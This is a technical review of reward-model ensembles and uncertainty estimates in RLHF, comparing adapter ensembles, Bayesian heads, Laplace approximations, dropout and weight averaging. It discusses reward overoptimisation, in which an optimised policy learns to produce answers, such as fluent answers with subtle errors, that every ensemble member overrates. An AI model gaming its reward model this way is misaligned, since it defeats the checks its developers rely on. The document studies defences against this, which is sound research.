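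Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, the error correlation was 0.44 and the effective size was 1.99. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, less than the best single judge's 95.5%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on 99.5%.

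In these studies, models from the same family made more correlated errors than models from different families, but the size of the gap varied. In Kohli's main test, the error correlation was 0.05 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for other pairs, and on RewardBench it was 0.11 higher. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a larger gap among 17 models that answer questions about images, where the average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. In both studies, models from the same family had different weights, so these gaps probably understate the effect of sharing a backbone.

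Chen compared repeated answers from a single language model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy, using a hard set of multiple-choice questions. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the different models. Combining three answers from different models also gave a better result than combining three from the single model, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Adapters should fall somewhere between these cases, since they change the model but keep most of it.

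### Why the average correlation is not enough

If every member gives the worse of two answers a higher score, any weighted average of their scores with positive weights, including the mean, also favours the worse answer. The ensemble's accuracy on pairs of answers therefore can't exceed 1 minus the rate at which all members make this error together. The earlier example with three members showed that correlations between pairs of members do not determine this rate, and Chen proves the same for larger ensembles.

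One of Chen's models shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 5% of comparisons contain a trap that fools every member, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error. On all other comparisons each member errs independently with probability 0.2. Each member is then wrong 24% of the time, and the error correlation is only 0.17. Now take a second ensemble with the same accuracy and correlation but no traps, in which comparisons range gradually from easy to hard (the chance of an error follows a beta distribution):

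| | Two given members both wrong | All 5 members wrong | All 20 members wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traps | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Gradual difficulty | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.02% |

No measurement on pairs of members can distinguish the two ensembles. Adding members solves the problem in the second ensemble but not in the first, where an optimised policy could learn to produce the traps. The faults that Eisenstein and colleagues found resemble these traps.

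The test format also affects how often all models fail together. Chen gave the same 79 science questions to a group of language models with and without answer options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without options, but none with them. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference. A guess is right half the time in tests on pairs of answers, so these tests may also understate how often all members of a reward ensemble fail when they choose among many answers.

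### Where shared errors come from

Some errors come from the backbone. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different backbones with identical data and settings, and the trained models still differed systematically in the values they favoured. Differences between the Llama and Gemma base models were already visible in their word probabilities before any reward training. Adapters on one backbone all start with the same biases. Training can correct a bias if the preference data contradict it, but varying only the random seed gives no reason to expect the correction to differ between adapters.

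Evidence from robotics points the same way but is less conclusive. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements and whose members are separate heads on shared layers. Using five fully separate models instead brought the spread of predictions closer to their actual error by a factor of 2.0, but they had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. At equal capacity, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, which was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

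Preference data are another source of shared errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether reward models and language-model judges favor superficial features. The models chose answers with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of comparisons and longer answers in 60.1%. The researchers traced such biases to patterns in widely used training data. Training reward models on additional examples designed to break these patterns reduced the average gap between the models' preferences and people's by only 6.9%.

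Training adapters on different data keeps individual labelling mistakes from affecting all of them, but it doesn't remove preferences that most annotators share. If most annotators prefer long answers, every random shard contains that preference and every adapter learns it. Splitting the data by annotator could expose the preference only if it varies between annotators.

Wrong labels in the test data can exaggerate shared errors, but they are not always the main explanation. In the numerical-estimation study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong reference answer. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

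The loss can also cause errors that no choice of seed, data or backbone removes. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. The members of a large ensemble trained with this loss would all make the same error of ten percentage points on each pair.

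How much each kind of variation can be expected to help depends on the cause:

| Cause of shared error | New seeds | Different data | Different backbones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leanings of the backbone | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| Accidental labelling mistakes | Hardly | Yes | Partly |
| Preferences common to most annotators | No | Only if the mix of annotators changes | Hardly |
| Limits of the loss | No | No | No |

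Adapters on one backbone can use the first two kinds of variation but not the third. Developers could also train adapters with different losses, though this would make their scores harder to compare.

### An experiment that would measure independence

A suitable experiment would vary seeds, data and backbones separately. For example, a developer could take four backbones from different pretraining runs, split the preference data into two random halves, and train three adapters with different seeds for each combination. The 24 reward models form 276 pairs:

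| What a pair shares | Number of pairs | Causes that can make its errors correlate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone and data | 24 | All |
| Backbone only | 36 | Backbone, annotators' common preferences, loss |
| Data only | 108 | Labelling mistakes, annotators' common preferences, loss |
| Neither | 108 | Annotators' common preferences, loss |

Comparing the average error correlations in these rows would show how much each shared ingredient contributes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) gives some reason to expect a clear pattern, since it found that the more two models differed in training, the more often exactly one of them was right. The backbones should have similar accuracy, so that differences in quality don't distort the comparison, and their history should be known. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the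 questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

The answers should come from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. Each reward model would compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, and would be wrong if it scored the incorrect one higher. A useful report would include accuracy, the error correlation, and the rate at which all members are wrong on the same problem. If that rate is about 5%, estimating it with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 problems. Chen had 330, which gives a typical error of almost a quarter of its value.

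To see what happens during optimisation, the developer would train one policy against a single member and another against an ensemble, save each policy at several KL divergences, and score the same answers with every reward model. Optimising against one member exploits mistakes that the others don't necessarily share, so disagreement should grow, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues. Optimising against the ensemble's mean score favours answers that all members overrate, so their errors might become more correlated when the developer needs them to be independent.

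Each condition needs several seeds. In the hallucination experiments, more training examples seemed to reduce the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5% with one seed, but the average over three other seeds stayed at about 4% for every training-set size.

A first step that needs less compute could be to train adapters on the 15 pretrained T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues released, using the original preference data and five seeds for each model. This would show directly whether adapters agree with each other more than fully fine-tuned reward models do.

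Tasks with checkable answers can't show whether members share a bias about tone or helpfulness. A developer could plant such a bias, for instance by changing some labels in one half of the data to favour longer answers. If members trained on the other half scored long answers lower, the disagreement would reveal the bias. If the developer changed labels in both halves, all members should learn the bias, and their disagreement should reveal little.

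## How do adapter ensembles compare with other ways to estimate reward uncertainty?

No method is best in every setting. In *RewardUQ*, apparently the broadest comparison so far, adapter ensembles beat methods with a frozen backbone when the backbone was a general-purpose language model. The frozen-backbone methods improved a lot when the backbone had already been trained on reward data. One of them, a single linear head whose uncertainty is calculated with a formula, did best in most settings. *RewardUQ* didn't test reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method protects best against overoptimisation.

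### The four methods in RewardUQ

Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u.

The head ensemble puts 20 small neural networks on a frozen backbone. Each has two layers of 128 units and turns the last hidden state into a score. The mean of the 20 scores is r and their standard deviation is u. The backbone runs only once per answer.

The adapter ensemble has eight members, each with a rank-16 adapter and its own linear head. It computes r and u the same way but needs eight passes through the backbone.

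The dropout method has no scoring head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy π then implies a reward:

r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π₀ is the policy before training and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. To estimate uncertainty, the method sets random entries of the last hidden state to zero just before the output layer. It does this 20 times and measures the spread of the resulting rewards. All 20 rewards come from one trained network, so they share any error in its hidden state.

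The Bayesian linear head has a single score, w·h, where h is the last hidden state and w holds the head's weights. Its uncertainty comes from a Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible values of w as a normal distribution around the trained ones. The distribution is narrow in directions that the data determine well:

u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where H = λI + Σ(h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ now sets the strength of the regularisation. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, λ = 1, and there are 99 training comparisons. In each, the two answers differ by 1 in the first entry and 0 in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with hidden state (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

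The labels don't appear in H, so the uncertainty would still be 0.1 if annotators had labelled all 99 comparisons wrongly. The full Laplace approximation gives a comparison more weight the closer the trained head's predicted probability is to 0.5. *RewardUQ* omits the weights so that a program can add new comparisons without recalculating the whole sum.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to avoid ensembles in this way. Even adapter ensembles need extra memory and computation, so the goal was an uncertainty estimate that developers could add to any trained reward model.

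### When does a prediction count as confident?

*RewardUQ* turns each score r, with uncertainty u, into an interval from r − β·u to r + β·u. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. For example, if the scores are 2 and 1, both uncertainties are 0.2 and β = 2, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. If both uncertainties are 0.3 instead, the intervals overlap and the prediction is not confident.

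Offsets between members can make this rule give the wrong result, just as they inflate the raw standard deviation. Suppose three members give answer A scores of 1, 2 and 3, and answer B scores of 0, 1 and 2. Every member scores A one point higher than B. Yet u is 1 for both answers, and with β = 2 the intervals are 0 to 4 and −1 to 3, so the prediction counts as unconfident. Measuring the uncertainty of the score difference would avoid this. For the Bayesian head, that means replacing h with h_A − h_B in the formula for u.

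To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts a penalty for confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T).

T and F are the shares of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the shares that are also confident. Four invented models show how the score behaves:

| Accuracy | Confident when correct | Confident when wrong | Ranking score |
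| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 0.52 |

The first and third models are confident about every prediction, so they provide no uncertainty estimate. Informative intervals raise the score at 80% accuracy but lower it at 90%, because at 90% the model loses more credit on correct predictions it marks as uncertain than it saves on wrong ones. A high ranking score can therefore come from good uncertainty estimates, high accuracy, or narrow intervals.

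*RewardUQ* also applies two calibration limits when it chooses settings: the ECE must be at most 0.05, and a second error, which measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, must be at most 0.01. These limits don't rule out uninformative uncertainty estimates either. If all intervals have zero width, the second error is half the ECE, so a model with an ECE of 0.02 meets both limits.

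### What RewardUQ found

The researchers chose learning rates and other settings on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training and 1,000 validation comparisons. They also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested all the models on RewardBench. The backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models, built from Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. They used adapters and dropout only on backbones with up to 4 billion parameters.

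Dropout, like adapters, beat both frozen-backbone methods when training started from a general-purpose model. Starting from a Skywork model raised the frozen-backbone methods' accuracy and their share of confident correct predictions. With that starting point, the Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* makes no general recommendation.

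As backbones grew larger, gains in the ranking score shrank, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Calibration was similar across the methods, with an ECE typically below 0.10. One exception was the head ensemble on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where the error of the bounds rose sharply.

Some details of the set-up make it hard to tell how much the adapters themselves contributed:

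- The adapter ensemble had eight members, while the head ensemble had 20. With normally distributed scores, a standard deviation from eight members is typically off by about 27%, and one from 20 members by about 16%. The Bayesian head's formula has no such sampling noise.
- The adapters trained with batches of 16 comparisons and the other methods with batches of 64. In one pass over UltraFeedback, that gives each adapter about 3,900 updates instead of 970.
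- The value of β was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head, and *RewardUQ* gives none for the adapters. The ranking score depends on the width of the intervals, so the choice of β may explain part of the Bayesian head's lead.

Fixed test pairs are also an easier case than the answers of an optimised policy. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to keep the noise of policy training out of the comparison. This is a sensible first step, but a method could lead on RewardBench and still assign low uncertainty to the unusual answers a policy finds.

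*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that no established method was consistently best. For each method, it measured the error of the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, using three preference datasets. With dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks, this error was usually lower than for a random half, but the results varied between datasets and measures. The paper's own method did best.

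Developers can also train a reward model to predict a variance along with its score, as in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). If half of all readers like a joke and half don't, that variance can be high however many comparisons they collect, whereas disagreement between ensemble members should fall as the data grow. *RewardUQ* covers only the kind of uncertainty that more data should reduce.

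### A Laplace approximation for one adapter

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to a whole adapter instead of a head. They train one adapter reward model as usual and then estimate how far its weights could move before it fits the preference data clearly worse. The variance of a score is

Λ(x, y) = gᵀΣg,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights and Σ is the estimated covariance of those weights. An answer has high uncertainty if its score is sensitive to weights that the data leave undetermined.

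The rank-8 adapter in the earlier storage example has 4.2 million weights, so the full Σ would have almost 18 trillion entries. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the method therefore approximates Σ with products of smaller matrices, which it then has to compress. The method also needs a backward pass through the model at test time. Together, the forward and backward passes take roughly as much computation as two or three forward passes, much less than the eight passes of *RewardUQ*'s adapter ensemble.

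The test by Yang and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its reward model had only 70 million parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. When a single ordinary reward model was used for best-of-n selection, the gold score of the selected answers eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace uncertainty from the reward gave better results.

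They also built an ensemble of adapters with different initialisations and data orders. The ensemble clearly beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further, so the two methods can complement each other, at least at this size. However, the baseline ensemble appears to use the plain mean of its members' rewards, so the test doesn't compare the Laplace penalty with the usual penalty for disagreement between members.

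Their combined penalty doesn't include disagreement between members either. For n members it uses the variance

(Λ₁ + … + Λₙ) / n²,

which assumes that the members' errors are independent. With five members and equal variances, this is 0.2Λ. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, as in some of the estimates for separately trained reward models, the variance would be 0.6Λ, three times as large. The formula also misses the case in which every member is sure of its own score but the scores are far apart.

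Newer tests outside reward modelling give conflicting results on whether such approximations are worth the effort. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) describes a different Bayesian adapter that takes 1.23 times as long to train as an ordinary one and needs almost no extra memory. It lists three times the time and memory for an ensemble of three, but training the members one after another would avoid most of the extra memory.

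In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), on the other hand, two separately trained members gave uncertainty estimates that tracked a robot's success much better than those from a last-layer Laplace approximation. Fitting the approximation took about five hours, longer than training the second member. The approximation also ignored correlations between weights, which *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian head includes. This may be one reason the Bayesian approach did well in *RewardUQ* but badly here.

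### Several heads on one backbone

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested an ensemble of three linear heads on a shared backbone during reinforcement learning. They trained the backbone as well as the heads, and used the lowest of the three heads' scores as the ensemble's score. They compared this ensemble with a single reward model and with three separate models. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same OPT family supplied the gold scores.

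With the single model, the gold score, averaged over three seeds, showed the usual rise and fall over 15 passes of PPO training. The three heads and the three separate models reached similar gold scores. The heads needed one pass of reward training, while each separate model had three.

Zhang and colleagues found heads somewhat less effective than adapters, so the two results from 2024 don't fully agree. Ahmed and colleagues used no adapters, and their backbone kept changing while the heads trained. Their experiment used only three seeds and an old model family, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for separate models.

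A more recent test comes from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the study with ten heads on a frozen Gemma model. The researchers first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 comparisons until the loss fell to 0.3, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then added nine heads, froze the backbone and trained all the heads together, which took another seven hours.

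The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 on each of four groups of RewardBench answers. The score difference between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied from head to head, so constant offsets don't explain all the disagreement. The researchers conclude that the heads had learned meaningfully different preferences.

The random start of the heads may be a simpler explanation. The second phase had 2,060 AdamW steps, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁵ towards zero. That can move each weight by roughly 0.01, while a usual random start gives the 2,048 weights of such a head a typical size of 0.01 to 0.02. The heads could therefore keep much of their starting values. For purely random heads with weights of typical size s, the variance of the scores is

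s²·‖h‖².

This source of disagreement depends only on the length of the hidden state, not on whether the training data contained similar answers. Training the heads for longer, or checking whether the variance is lower for familiar answers, would show how much it contributes.

In reinforcement learning, the researchers then multiplied each answer's KL penalty by the variance σ², so the policy had to stay closer to its starting point on answers that the heads disagreed about. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this change and 80 without it, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality:

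| | Ordinary PPO | Penalty scaled by σ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average reward is within the noise, but the results became much more consistent. The researchers adjusted the overall strength of the penalty so that both groups moved about equally far from the starting policy. The experiment lacks a control in which the same variances are shuffled between answers. If the shuffled version were equally consistent, the benefit would come from varying the penalty rather than from how well the variances predict the heads' errors.

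### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights into one network, so scoring needs a single pass. The method relies on the observation that when fine-tuned models share their pretraining, one can usually interpolate linearly between their weights without getting a model that performs badly.

A short calculation shows when the averaged network should behave like the ensemble. Write each member's weights as the average θ̄ plus a deviation δᵢ. The deviations sum to zero, so to first order they cancel in the mean score, and

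average of r(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄).

The remaining error grows with the square of the deviations, so averaging weights works best when the members are close together. Averaging scores does not have this restriction.

Averaging the adapter matrices separately can erase the adaptation. Suppose one member has the matrices B and A, and another has −B and −A. Both products equal BA, so the members are identical, but the averages of their matrices are zero. Averaging the products BᵢAᵢ and adding the result to the backbone avoids this problem. The heads should also start from the same initialization. If each head has its own random initialization, as in *RewardUQ*, the members' hidden states change in unrelated directions, and the average of the heads is unlikely to fit the average of the hidden states.

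Newer work on a related task gives some support for averaging weights instead of predictions. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged the weights of models that estimate the value of partial answers and used the merged model to guide a language model's writing. The merged model did about as well as a weighted average of the separate models' predictions. Its results were nearly identical when balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, slightly worse in one test with humour and better in one with summaries. The separate models represented different goals, so the test provides little evidence about averaging models that differ only in their seeds.

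Averaging the weights of several reward models leaves one model with one score, so there is no disagreement from which to estimate uncertainty. In Search Engine Journal, Montti quotes Ramé and colleagues as saying that the method doesn't fully remove biases in the preference data, and that they showed it was effective on summarisation.

### Separate full models

Coste and colleagues (2023) provided the main early evidence for ensembles of full models. They tested both the variance penalty and the minimum of the members' scores. Using the minimum should prevent a policy from exploiting an overrated answer as long as one member scores it correctly, but this fails when all the members share the error.

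Both cautious rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-n and improved the gold score by up to 70%. With PPO, they always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest without lowering performance. The reward models were tiny by current standards, but the rules remain common baselines. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares its method with ensembles of five reward models and with six averaged reward models.

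Full models can also have different backbones. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models for text and images built on Qwen and InternVL backbones with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding another model for diversity raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. But the added model may just have been better at text, and the test measured only accuracy, not whether disagreement predicts errors.

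### Which method suits which case

An adapter ensemble is reasonable when the only available backbone is a general-purpose model and the developer has enough compute to run several passes per answer. *RewardUQ* supports this for backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. Eight passes through a 4-billion-parameter backbone take about as much computation as one pass through a 32-billion-parameter one, so a single larger reward model is a reasonable alternative that would need more memory but might be more accurate.

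With a good reward-trained backbone, a Bayesian linear head is a sensible first choice because it needs only one forward pass and is easy to update with new comparisons. An ensemble of heads is an alternative that takes little more compute. Both methods depend on the backbone's hidden state, so neither is likely to capture a quality that the backbone doesn't represent.

A Laplace approximation suits a developer who already has one trained adapter and doesn't want to train more. Dropout makes sense mainly when a DPO policy already exists, since otherwise it requires training a full language model. Weight averaging suits a developer who wants a steadier score and doesn't need a warning when that score may be unreliable. Separate full models make sense when they are small, or when suitable reward models with different backbones can already be downloaded.

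Developers can also reduce computation by using a single reward model to shortlist answers for the ensemble. Scoring 200 answers with eight adapters takes 1,600 forward passes. If a single reward model first scores all 200 and selects the best 20, the adapters need only 160 more passes, for a total of 360. The shortlist will contain the answers that the single model overrates, which are the ones most useful to check with the ensemble.

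The table compares the methods for a 7-billion-parameter backbone with a hidden state of 4,096 entries. Ensembles have k members, and the adapters are the rank-8 ones from the storage example.

| Method | Trained parameters | Computation per score | What varies between members | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate full models | k × 7 billion | k passes | All weights, possibly the backbone | Coste and colleagues: best-of-n and PPO, small models |
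| Adapters | k × 4.2 million | k passes | Adapter and head | *RewardUQ*: fixed pairs, up to 4 billion parameters |
| Linear heads | k × 4,096, plus the backbone if it is trained too | 1 pass | Head | Ahmed and colleagues and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*: PPO, small policies |
| Small networks as heads | k × 0.5 million | 1 pass | Head | *RewardUQ*: fixed pairs |
| Bayesian linear head | 4,096 | 1 pass | No members; a formula gives the uncertainty | *RewardUQ*: fixed pairs, best in most settings |
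| Dropout on a DPO policy | 7 billion | 2 passes (trained and starting policy), 20 runs of the output layer | Which entries of the hidden state are zero | *RewardUQ*: fixed pairs, up to 4 billion parameters |
| Laplace over one adapter | 4.2 million | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No members; a formula gives the uncertainty | Yang and colleagues: best-of-n, 70 million parameters |
| Averaged weights | k × 7 billion | 1 pass | Nothing after averaging, so no uncertainty estimate | Ramé and colleagues: summarisation |
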